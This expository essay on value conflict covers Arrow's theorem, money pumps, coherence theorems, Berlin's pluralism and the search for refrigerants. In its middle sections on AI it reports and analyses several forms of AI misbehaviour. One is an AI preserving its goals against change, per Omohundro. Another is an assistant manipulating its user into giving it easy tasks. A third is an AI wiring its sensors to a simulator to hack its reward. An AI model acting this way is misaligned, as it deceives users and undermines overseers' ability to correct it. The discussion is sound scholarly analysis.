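According to *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), the Nakamura number is at most the number of voters unless some voter belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto. An agent that gives none of its values a veto can therefore be sure of avoiding cycles only if it has fewer options than values. Requiring unanimity gives every value a veto and prevents cycles, but it often gives no guidance. In the woman's case, it would leave A, B and C all unbeaten.

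### Whether the theorem applies within one agent

A theorem about societies may also apply to a single person with several values. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that individual choice is much simpler than collective choice. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, explain that Kavka saw a person who ranks options by several criteria as being in much the same position as a group. He suggested treating each value as belonging to a "subagent" and the person's choice as the outcome of a game between these subagents.

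One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the violinist with a family considers only her playing on weekdays and only her family on weekends. Coming home early on a weekday would lose her 1 point on playing and gain her 3 on family. Practising on a Saturday would lose her 1 point on family and gain her 3 on playing. She does neither, although doing both would leave her 2 points better off on each value. Giving each value its own part of the week can avoid a conflict, but it can also leave her worse off on both.

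Musialik and Musialik see an advantage in Kavka's approach, because players in a game can pursue goals that have no common measure. But the outcome also depends on the rules. If the violinist let her family's interests decide what she does every other weekday, she would behave differently with the same values. Kavka's approach therefore still needs an explanation of where the rules come from.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values within one person. Her argument relies on supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. If the flats' rents stay the same, so does their order on rent, whereas a voter can change their mind about the same candidates. Unrestricted domain, one of the theorem's conditions, requires a rule that would also work if the dearest flat came first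 on rent, and the woman will never need such a rule.

The independence condition also has no purpose if an agent has only one fixed set of rankings, because it compares what a rule does with different sets of rankings. One could reply that the woman will see other flats next year and wants a rule that works for those too. On this reading, A, B and C are labels for whatever flats she is considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this idea but warns that it is not the standard interpretation and that other parts of the theory would not make sense under it.

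Hurley's argument doesn't affect the cycle among the three flats, since that cycle needs only one set of rankings. There are also "single-profile" versions of Arrow's theorem, which Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved in 1976. These versions replace independence with neutrality, a condition that applies within one set of rankings. Neutrality requires the rule to treat two pairs of options in the same way if both pairs show the same pattern of rankings.

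The flats can show how such a result works if we also assume that the three values count equally. Suppose a fourth flat, A′, is next door to A and slightly worse in all three respects, but otherwise placed just as A is.

1. A is ahead of B by two values to one, B is ahead of C by two to one, and C is ahead of A by two to one. The rule must treat these three comparisons alike.
2. If being ahead by two to one made a flat better overall, there would be a cycle. If it made a flat worse, there would be a cycle in the other direction. So A, B and C must be equally good.
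3. A′ is also ahead of B by two to one, so it must be as good as B, and therefore as good as A.
4. But A is better than A′ on every value, so by weak Pareto it must be better overall. This is a contradiction.

So having one fixed set of rankings does not guarantee that an agent can combine them. But neutrality is easy to reject. A might be $400 a month cheaper than B, while B is only $5 cheaper than C. A rule that treats these two differences alike ignores their size, which matters to somebody who cares about rent. Hurley objected to neutrality on similar grounds.

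### Comparing how much each value is at stake

In *Sources of Transitivity*, the philosopher Daniel Muñoz gives an example in which the sizes of the differences remove a cycle. He imagines scoring the work of three philosophers.

| Philosopher | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

By majority rule, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina. Adding up the scores instead puts Dina first and Fumi last. Muñoz finds majority rule much less plausible for values than for voters, because an option can be slightly better in two ways and far worse in a third. His main point is that the cycle arises even though nobody's scores change from one comparison to the next.

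An agent with comparable scores can still end up in a cycle if it doesn't use them consistently. Muñoz discusses a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was considering a fireplace for his house. An $800 fireplace seemed better than none, and a more comfortable one seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz suggests that cost decides when the difference in cost is large, and comfort decides when it is smaller. This rule produces a cycle with only two values. If Temkin had set a price on each level of comfort and stuck to it, at least one of the three judgements would have had to change.

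Chapman (2010), in *Preference, Pluralism, and Proportionality*, shows how adding up the scores follows from four assumptions. First, the overall ranking has no cycles. Second, an option that is better in one respect and no worse in any other is better overall. Third, it doesn't matter which value gets which score. Fourth, only the differences between two options' scores matter, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

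Suppose one option scores (1, 3, 3) on three values and another scores (4, 1, 1). The second is as good as (1, 1, 4), which has the same scores in a different order. Subtracting 2 from the last score of each option leaves (1, 3, 1) against (1, 1, 2). Reordered, (1, 3, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 3), which is better than (1, 1, 2) on the last value and equal on the rest. So the first option, which totals 7, must beat the second, which totals 6, and the same method works for any two totals.

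Chapman does not think an agent with very different values has to accept this result. He prefers to multiply the scores, following a rule John Nash proposed for bargaining. If going on tour scores 10 for the violinist's playing and 0 for her family, and joining the orchestra scores 4 on each, adding favours the tour by 10 to 8, but multiplying favours the orchestra by 16 to 0. When she multiplies, she doesn't need a common unit, because doubling all the family scores doubles every product without changing their order. But she does need to know what counts as zero. If she added 10 to every family score, the tour would win by 100 to 56.

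A rougher method is to grade the options. Suppose flat A is good on rent and commute but poor on light. B is good on light and acceptable on the other two, while C is excellent on commute, acceptable on light and poor on rent. These grades give the same three rankings as before, but A's middle grade is good, while B's and C's are acceptable. If the number of values is odd, choosing by the middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The method works only if "good" means the same for light as it does for rent.

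All these methods require comparing values in some way. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences does not avoid Arrow's result unless the strengths are comparable between voters. Similarly, knowing the rent in dollars and the light in hours of sunshine does not help the woman unless she can say how much an hour of sunshine is worth, and then she is back to using a weighted sum.

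Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have any such common scale. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index, a measure of research citations, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. They think that nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, and that people who choose without a common scale will sometimes be inconsistent, as Arrow's theorem implies. But people do make choices like this, and some can give reasons for the rate at which they trade one thing for another. Inconsistent choices could also come from applying a common scale carelessly.

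### Values that leave gaps

If an agent's values have no common scale, they may also leave some pairs of options unranked. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) studies people with several identities, such as parent and musician, each of which ranks only some of the options. Binder keeps unrestricted domain despite Hurley's objection, partly because a general procedure should work for people with different identities.

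The first result is even more restrictive than Arrow's. Suppose a person's overall preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Suppose also that for each pair of options, some identity decides when all the others have gaps, and that extra support for an option never counts against it. Binder proves that if there are at least three options, one identity must then dictate everything, including the gaps, so that where it has no preference, neither does the person. Under Arrow's theorem, the other values could at least break the dictator's ties.

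Binder shows that letting any identity settle a pair when all the others have gaps can cause cycles with as few as two identities and four options, even though this rule may seem fairer. For example, suppose a woman is choosing between these jobs.

| Job | Town | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northtown | teaching |
| 2 | Northtown | orchestra |
| 3 | Southtown | orchestra |
| 4 | Southtown | teaching |

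As a parent, she can compare the hours of jobs in the same town, but the towns are too different for her to compare jobs across them. She prefers job 1 to job 2 and job 3 to job 4. As a musician, she can compare orchestras with orchestras and teaching posts with teaching posts, and she prefers 2 to 3 and 4 to 1. Her preferences as a parent and as a musician don't conflict over any pair of jobs, but together they make her prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1.

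Binder's solution is a condition called value consistency. If one identity prefers x to y, and the same or another identity prefers y to z, then at least one identity must prefer x to z. The woman's identities don't meet this condition, because she prefers 1 to 2 as a parent and 2 to 3 as a musician, but has no preference between 1 and 3 in either role.

When the condition holds, a person can safely prefer one option to another whenever at least one identity favours it and none opposes it. Suppose this rule ranks x above y and y above z. By value consistency, some identity must prefer x to z. If another identity preferred z to x, then since some identity prefers x to y, value consistency would require some identity to prefer z to y, and the rule would not have ranked y above z. The rule therefore ranks x above z.

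The flats pass the test because, for any two of them, each is better than the other on at least one value. But for the same reason, the rule leaves all three unranked. It avoids the cycle by giving the woman no preference among them. She can still choose flat D if she finds it, because D is better than the other three on every value.

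## Whether an agent must remove the inconsistency at all

Suppose a woman prefers whichever of two flats most of her values favour, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The cycle may seem harmless if she already rents one of them and never has to choose among all three. The best-known argument that she should remove it anyway is the money pump, in which somebody uses the cycle to take her money.

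Suppose she rents flat A, and a letting agent offers her a series of swaps for $1 each.

| Offer | Swap | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for C | she prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C for B | she prefers B to C | $2 |
| 3 | B for A | she prefers A to B | $3 |

She is back in flat A and $3 poorer, and the letting agent can start again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a similar example in which a new professor pays the dean $20 for each swap of job contracts and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

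To conclude that the woman's preferences are irrational, one needs several premises:

- She prefers each flat strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and concern only the flats and the money.
- She considers each offer as if it were the last.
- Somebody can supply all three flats, and offers all three swaps in the right order.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
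- Preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

She could revise her preferences, avoid people who might offer the swaps, or look ahead and refuse some of them.

### Revising the preferences

Dropping any one of the three preferences would break the cycle. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system's preferences fit a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that cause it to lose resources for no benefit. An agent that can change its own preferences therefore has a reason to remove the cycle. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, cite him among the theorists who assume that an advanced AI would either start out rational or make itself rational.

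They also report his view that such a system would normally try to preserve its utility function, because if its goals changed, it would do less to achieve its present ones. That is a reason against pruning. If a woman stopped preferring C to A, she would turn down an honest landlord's offer that she now wants.

### Keeping away from the swaps

Avoiding the letting agent counts as changing the world. It removes the sequence of swaps from her options and leaves all three of her preferences unchanged.

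If she refuses to deal with the agent, she also misses good offers. Suppose the agent has a flat D that is brighter than hers, closer to her work and $100 a month cheaper. By refusing, she saves $3 but pays $1,200 a year more in rent.

She would lose less under a narrower restriction. If she allows herself only one swap, she ends up in C, which she prefers to A. After two swaps, she would be $2 poorer and in B, which she likes less than A. But even this limit would stop her from taking flat D if it came up after she had moved to C.

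She could also look for a market with several letting agents, since a rival has a reason to offer the same swap for less than $1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

Changing the world can also protect an agent whose preferences shift over time. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent values $30 due on Wednesday at 10 and $16 due on Tuesday at 8, so it prefers the $30. On Tuesday, it values the $30 at 15 and the $16 at 16, so it prefers the $16. A dealer could charge it a small fee on Monday to swap the $16 for the $30, and another on Tuesday to swap back.

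The agent could change how it discounts the future, but Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it might bind its future self instead. For example, it could arrange on Monday for the Tuesday payment to be unavailable. Binding its future self is harder if the agent can't foresee what that self will face. They also consider an AI that deliberately makes its future self less intelligent or less informed, which could lead that future self to make bad decisions.

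Gustafsson would not accept this as a defence of cyclic preferences. In his view, rationality can't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the woman is to meet such a letting agent. He does not claim that her cycle will probably harm her. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses long-standing objections showing that people can avoid exploitation without resolving the underlying irrationality. Staying away from the agent can therefore protect her money, but it doesn't show that her preferences are rational.

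### Planning ahead

The swaps in the table work only on someone who doesn't look ahead, an objection that *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also makes. Suppose the woman knows that all three offers are coming. She can predict that once she is in B, she will pay to return to A. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead her back to A with $3 less, and she would rather stay in C. So she accepts only the first offer, paying $1 for a flat she prefers to her old one.

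Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version but describes another that works on people who plan. The woman starts in flat A, and the letting agent announces three offers. She will receive each offer only if she has refused the earlier ones.

1. Pay $1, stay in A, and end the dealings.
2. Move to B for free.
3. Move to C for free.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A without paying. But she can predict that she would accept the third, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B even after paying $1, so she pays.

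A limit of one swap no longer protects her, because she never makes more than one. She could sign an agreement with her landlord that rules out moving, which would remove the last two offers. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original problem didn't contain, and that the agreement might cost money. If it costs 50 cents, she loses 50 cents instead of $1. If it costs more than $1, she will pay the letting agent instead.

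She could instead plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. The difficulty comes at the last offer, when she can no longer lose her dollar and is choosing only between living in A and living in C. Gustafsson argues that choosing A would be irrational because she prefers C. If making the plan changes her preference, she has revised her preferences after all. If she turns down C just because she planned to, she is giving weight to a past decision whose purpose no longer applies.

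Whether an agent must remove the inconsistency is not settled. Raleigh reports in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the philosopher Arif Ahmed concluded in 2017 that foresight could protect people with cyclic preferences from every money pump then known. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a new one in 2020 to get around this defence. Cubitt and Sugden show in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps without meeting any of the standard consistency assumptions.

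### Gaps instead of a cycle

Incomplete preferences need separate treatment because an agent that has them can avoid the money pump without acting against any preference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a man prefers neither, and adding a few dollars to either one wouldn't make him prefer it.

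Raleigh warns that such cases don't show on their own that preference gaps are rational. Someone might have no preference between careers in law and philosophy, and still have none when the law career pays $1,000 more. This person may have a preference gap. But if we assume completeness, meaning that everyone either has a preference or is indifferent, the same case shows that indifference is not transitive. We therefore need a separate reason to give up completeness and keep transitivity.

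Now suppose the man has the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, then offers to swap them back for $1. The man has no preference against either swap, so he might accept both and lose $1. Unlike the woman with the cycle, he can refuse without going against his preferences.

Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, which would prevent the loss. Once the man has given up the egg, he may keep the album, but he may not go back to the egg with $1 less. He can follow this policy without acting against a preference, because he doesn't prefer the egg minus $1 to the album.

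The policy would also protect the woman with cyclic preferences, but it would make her act against them at the last of the letting agent's three announced offers. She has already turned down B, which she prefers to C, so the policy forbids C and makes her stay in A, even though she prefers C to A. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to go against its preferences assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and hers are not.

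Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for gaps. The man has the egg, and the dealer announces four offers, each available only if he refuses all the earlier ones.

1. Pay $1, keep the egg, and end the dealings.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg, and end the dealings.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and $1 for the album.

At the fourth offer, he might keep the egg or pay $1 for the album. So if he refuses the third offer, he might end up paying $1 for the album, and he has no chance of an outcome he prefers to getting the album for free. He would therefore accept the third offer. That means the second offer is a choice between paying $2 to keep the egg and getting the album for free, and he could choose either. So if he refuses the first offer, he might end up paying $2 to keep the egg, and he has no chance of an outcome he prefers to keeping it for $1. If he avoids risks like these, he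 pays $1 at once, although he could have kept the egg for nothing.

Thornley's policy removes both risks, so the man can safely turn down the first offer. After refusing the free album, he won't pay $1 for it, and after refusing to pay $1 to keep the egg, he won't pay $2 to keep it.

Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. On this view, the fact that the album was free a moment ago can't make it irrational to pay $1 for it now, because the free option is gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's policy, and a related rule that Sami Petersen worked out formally, give strong reason to doubt this assumption. But Thornley is asking whether a capable agent will have complete preferences. For that, he needs to show only that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow the policy and would do better if it did, not that the man would be irrational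 to break it.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Much of this debate concerns the claim that theorems show any agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who make this claim often conclude that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers.

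Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do describe guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

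Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent must remove the inconsistency. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on his money pump against preferential gaps. Gustafsson's argument against strict cycles doesn't need completeness, which is why the woman's strict cycle puts her in a worse position than the man.

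A critic replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, with a negative amount meaning that someone would have to pay it. Write p(x, y) for the price of moving from x to y. If no round trip has a positive total price, then

p(x, y) > 0 and p(y, z) > 0 imply p(z, x) < 0.

Otherwise, whoever sold the agent the trip from x to y to z and back to x would make a profit. Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent can name a price for every move.

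The critic thought Thornley was using "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that an informal description of a theorem needn't list every assumption. But the critic agreed that completeness was open to doubt, and that coherence theorems can't show that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to expect that an AI will have goals.

### A committee with vetoes

An agent with gaps in its preferences can be pictured as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto over any change. If one subagent judges flats by rent, another by light and a third by commute, the woman will stay in whichever of the three flats she already has, because any move would be worse on at least one of these values.

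Suppose an agent moves to a new flat only if the move is better by at least one of her values and worse by none. If saving money is one of those values, nobody can pump money out of her, because no series of such moves can bring her back to the same flat with less money. But she will also refuse a flat that is much brighter and closer to work if it costs $5 a month more.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members can do better by making a contract. John and David share a pizza order. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both agreed to give up these vetoes, they could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

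The contract can also pay if they expect to get only one of these offers. Suppose they value the pizzas as follows.

| | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If they change from mushroom to anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 3. If they change from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains 3 and David loses 1. If the two offers are equally likely, each expects to gain 1 from the contract. If the chance of the mushroom offer is q, John expects to gain 3 − 4q and David 4q − 1, so both expect to gain only when q is between 1/4 and 3/4.

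The committee closes a gap in its preferences by making the contract. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its members want and which offers it expects. If it is never offered anchovy pizzas, the two vetoes don't make its members worse off.

### Choosing with the conflict unresolved

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that people often have to act before they have settled which of their values should prevail, and can do so rationally. On his account, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one of the value weightings the person has not ruled out.

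Levi's rule gives guidance even while a conflict continues. The violinist might score a tour at 10 for playing and 0 for family, staying at home at 0 and 10, and the local orchestra at 7 and 7. If she hasn't ruled out any weights, all three options are admissible. If she has decided only that playing deserves between 40 and 60 percent of the weight, she should join the orchestra, even though she hasn't settled on an exact weight. If the orchestra scored only 4 on each value, it would be inadmissible, because no weighting would put it first.

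A person who follows this rule might choose by one weighting today and another tomorrow, and so lose money over a series of choices. Levi held that arguments from a sequence of choices have no validity, according to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), which disputes his view. Someone less sure than Levi could combine his rule with Thornley's policy of remembering what they have turned down.

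Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational agents don't need complete preferences. They add that maximising many utility functions consistently would take an impractical amount of computation, so even an agent that could become fully coherent might not find it worthwhile. They suggest building AI systems that are coherent only within a context. People are already somewhat like this, because they have different aims and duties as parents and as workers.

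An AI with a separate set of goals for each context can still have an incentive to influence which contexts it faces. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for an easy task and 6 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total. It has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easy tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should compare two courses of events only if it gets the same tasks at the same times in both, and otherwise have a gap in its preferences. It would then try to do each task well without preferring one set of tasks to another.

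They argue against requiring completeness, but this design is an untested proposal, and they say it remains unclear how to build such preferences at scale. Having no preference about which tasks it gets would remove the assistant's reason to manipulate the user. The assistant might still do so, because an agent with a gap between two options may choose either.

*Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a post written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, goes further and suggests that inconsistency could be useful. An agent can only observe the world through its own internal states, so it might satisfy its goals by manipulating those states. For example, an AI that wants to see as many paperclips as possible could connect its sensors to a simulator. The post conjectures that having conflicting preferences helps stop agents from doing this.

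Its example is Alice, who wants to be successful but can judge her success only by how successful she feels. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel like a failure. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and feels guilty about not trying. The guilt leads her to apply, which gives her a better chance of real success.

This is a conjecture, which the author hopes to formalise and test. One commenter objected that people often manipulate their own feelings, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing rather than the feeling. The example also doesn't show that Alice needs to be inconsistent. If she expects to lose 2 points of felt success by applying and 3 points to guilt by not applying, adding the two together is enough to make her apply. Her second goal helps because it is harder to satisfy by avoiding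 the application, and even that goal would not help if she were willing to lie to her friend.

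## When no arrangement of the world satisfies all the values

An agent with conflicting preferences can often avoid being exploited, but avoiding exploitation isn't enough to satisfy its values. To satisfy them all by changing the world, it has to reach a coherent region, where it can keep satisfying them all at once. Sometimes no such region exists, and an agent that keeps looking for one wastes resources it could have used to pursue its values.

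### Four ways a coherent region can be missing

A conflict between values may be necessary, meaning that no possible world satisfies them all. Suppose a man has promised each of his two children more than half of his estate. He cannot keep both promises however rich he becomes, because the two shares add up to more than the whole estate.

In other cases the values are compatible, but they can't all be satisfied because of the laws of nature or a shortage of resources. An astronaut wants to live on Mars and to chat with her daughter on Earth without long pauses. A radio signal takes at least three minutes each way, because nothing travels faster than light. Her values are consistent by Marcus's definition, since some possible world has faster signals, but no one can bring that world about. Shortages are often easier to overcome. For example, a couple who can't afford a honeymoon by both the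 sea and the mountains can save up.

An arrangement that satisfies all the values may also be possible, but the agent can reach it only by violating one of them on the way. A mother wants to work as a nurse and to be at home with her young son every night. The local clinic would give her daytime shifts once she qualified, but the only training course lasts two years and is in a distant city. Taking the course would violate the one value she now satisfies, being home every night. If she would accept some nights away, she can weigh them against a career in nursing, but if she thinks a parent must never be away overnight, she can't take the course.

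Finally, circumstances that suit all of an agent's values may not last. For example, a family that wants peace and low rent moves to a cheap, quiet village near a railway station. Other families move there for the same reasons, and within a few years the rents are high and the lanes are full of cars.

In engineering, conflicts in the meaning of values may be the least common kind. Ishmaev, Vermaas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 researchers and support staff at Delft University of Technology about safety in experiments. They write in *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* that such conflicts are relatively rare and that most value conflicts arise from what the values require in practice. For example, nanoparticles in car tyres can save fuel but may escape into the environment. The claim about rarity is part of their theoretical framework, and they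 did not count conflicts of each kind.

### Berlin's incompatible goods

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some conflicts are unavoidable even among the things people value most. His value pluralism holds that there are many ultimate values, that they are more than matters of taste, and that no single measure ranks them all. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he called it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot exist together. A world that contained every good at once would therefore be incoherent as well as out of reach. He pointed out, for example, that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs. The goods he thought could conflict include liberty and equality, justice and mercy, and spontaneity and careful planning.

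Values can be plural without being incompatible. Kuran's diner may have no common measure for a fair tip and an early night, but can have both with a $1 bill. A single value can also produce conflict, since someone who cares only about hearing live music may still have to miss one of two concerts. So the plurality of goods doesn't show that they are incompatible, and Berlin's argument depends on his examples.

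One reply is that these goods conflict only if people demand the maximum of each. Suppose the wolves and the lambs share a valley of 10 square miles. If the wolves need at least a square miles to roam in and the lambs need at least b to graze safely, a fence can satisfy both as long as

a + b ≤ 10.

If the wolves need 5 miles and the lambs need 4, both fit with a mile to spare. This answers Berlin's remark about total liberty for wolves. He probably would not have objected, since he thought people could reduce such conflicts through compromise, trading some liberty for some equality.

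Changing the world doesn't resolve every conflict between values. If the wolves need 7 square miles and the lambs need 6, no fence can give both enough land when there are fewer than 13 square miles to divide, and lowering either figure to make them fit would be revising the values. Some values also aren't a matter of amounts. Suppose a judge thinks that justice requires giving every offender exactly the sentence they deserve, and that mercy sometimes requires giving less. Even one merciful sentence is unjust by this standard, so asking for only a little mercy doesn't resolve the conflict.

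The judge might instead decide that she has specified her values wrongly. If justice only forbids punishing people more than they deserve, it leaves room for mercy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar reply to Berlin about liberty. A law against assault reduces liberty if liberty is the freedom to do whatever one likes, but not if it is the freedom to do what one likes while respecting other people's rights.

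Ibo van de Poel, one of the philosophers who wrote about moral overload, applies this approach to seat belts. An alarm that sounds until the driver fastens the belt restricts freedom if freedom means having no constraints. But if freedom means being able to make considered choices, the alarm may support it by reminding a driver who forgot.

Berlin had already resisted this kind of move in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he insisted that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice". Someone who gives up freedom for other people's sake may be right to do so, but has still lost some freedom. A reasonable test of a new specification is whether people who already held the value would agree that it describes what they cared about. The forgetful driver might well accept the new account of freedom, but a victim who wanted the offender to serve the full sentence would probably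 reject the judge's new account of justice.

Some of the conflicts also disappear at the scale of a society. Nobody can be both a lifelong hermit and a devoted parent, but a society can have room for both. Berlin was right that some values conflict necessarily. To know whether a particular conflict is necessary, we need to know exactly what each value requires, how much of it is enough, and whether one life has to satisfy both.

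### The search for a better refrigerant

A refrigerant is the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator or an air-conditioned room. For about a century, chemists and engineers have been looking for one that satisfies every value. Ideally, it would not catch fire or poison anyone, would cool efficiently, and would not harm the ozone layer or the climate.

Many early refrigerators used toxic fluids such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In the 1920s, Thomas Midgley and two colleagues looked for a better refrigerant (McLinden and Huber, 2020, *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*). They worked through the periodic table and ruled out elements whose compounds were mostly toxic, unstable or not volatile enough, which left eight. Their search led to R-12, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that doesn't burn and has low toxicity. Commercial production began in 1931.

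R-12 seemed to satisfy every value until scientists discovered in the 1970s and 1980s that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are harmless to ozone and just as safe to handle. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, R-134a, which replaced R-12 in cars, warms the planet about 1,300 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Scientists knew this in the 1980s, but the industry thought the warming effect was low enough. In 2016 governments agreed to eventually cut HFCs by 85 percent.

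Van de Poel's example of value conflict in design is the replacement of the refrigerant R-12 in household refrigerators. Replacing other atoms in a refrigerant's molecules with hydrogen makes it break down sooner in the air, which is better for the environment, but also makes it more flammable. Engineers set a minimum standard for each property and settled on R-134a. They could do this despite Arrow's theorem, because a refrigerant can meet every standard even if no rule can rank all the refrigerants.

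Environmental groups thought the environmental standard was too lenient. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant instead, and a German safety institute approved the refrigerator. Other European manufacturers then switched to flammable coolants such as isobutane. They now judged safety by whether the whole refrigerator was likely to explode instead of whether the coolant could burn. According to *Supporting Information to "Finding non-fluorinated alternatives to fluorinated gases used as refrigerants"*, isobutane has been common in household refrigerators since 1993 and is safe there. Its global warming potential is 0.006.

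This new specification passes the test suggested above, since people had wanted a coolant that doesn't burn in order to prevent fires. But it works only for small quantities. McLinden and Huber explain that the main US safety standard limits the concentration that a leak could produce in an occupied room to a quarter of the lowest concentration that can burn. If that lowest concentration is L and the volume of the room is V, the appliance may hold at most

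m = LV/4.

In a 30-cubic-metre kitchen, the limit for a fluid with an L of 0.04 kilograms per cubic metre is 0.3 kilograms. A household refrigerator usually holds less than 0.1 kilograms, but a home air conditioner may hold more than 1 kilogram. The same fluid can therefore satisfy all the values in one machine but not in another.

*Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants* (McLinden, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for fluids that would suit small air conditioners. The search started with PubChem, a public database of chemicals, including some that nobody has ever made.

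| Requirement | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Listed in PubChem | more than 60 million |
| No more than 18 atoms, all from Midgley's eight elements | 184,000 |
| GWP below 1,000 and a critical temperature between 320 and 420 kelvin | 138 |
| Stable, not known to be highly toxic, and efficient and compact enough | 27 |

No amount of pressure will turn a vapour into a liquid above its critical temperature. A critical temperature in this range suits small air conditioners. A compact fluid provides a lot of cooling per cubic metre of vapour, so it can work with a small compressor. Software rated an extremely poisonous gas as safer than R-134a, so the researchers had to check the published evidence on the toxicity of the remaining fluids themselves.

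They deliberately did not exclude flammable fluids. An earlier version of the search that excluded them and required a GWP below 200 had left only about a dozen candidates. Even with the looser limits, every efficient, low-toxicity fluid they found was at least slightly flammable. Ammonia was the most efficient, beating the standard mixture R-410A by 5.5 percent, but it is toxic. Propane was also slightly more efficient than R-410A, but it burns easily. Carbon dioxide doesn't burn, but it works at such high pressures that manufacturers would have to redesign their equipment.

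McLinden and colleagues conclude that finding a better fluid is "highly unlikely". Only small molecules make good refrigerants, and eight elements can form only a limited number of small, stable ones. The researchers estimated the properties of many candidates, and the GWP estimates were typically uncertain by a factor of about three, but they set loose limits to allow for such errors. Chemistry therefore seems to rule out a single fluid that satisfies all the values in small air conditioners of the present design, though the values are compatible in some possible worlds.

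### Where the search stands now

By late 2026, nobody had found a refrigerant that satisfied all the values in every kind of equipment. Mixing fluids eases the conflict. In *The hunt for refrigerant blends to replace R-134a*, Bell, Domanski and colleagues (2019) identified 14 nonflammable blends that performed about as well as R-134a, but their GWP was at most 51 percent lower. Eight marginally flammable blends had a GWP up to 99 percent lower. In an article from NIST, the US standards agency, Bell said, "If you really want nonflammability and efficiency, you won't get both."

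The replacements for R-410A have the same problem. McLinden and Huber report that the nonflammable blends available in 2020 had GWPs of about 540 or more. To meet the 2016 agreement, the average GWP across heating and cooling equipment has to fall below about 265.

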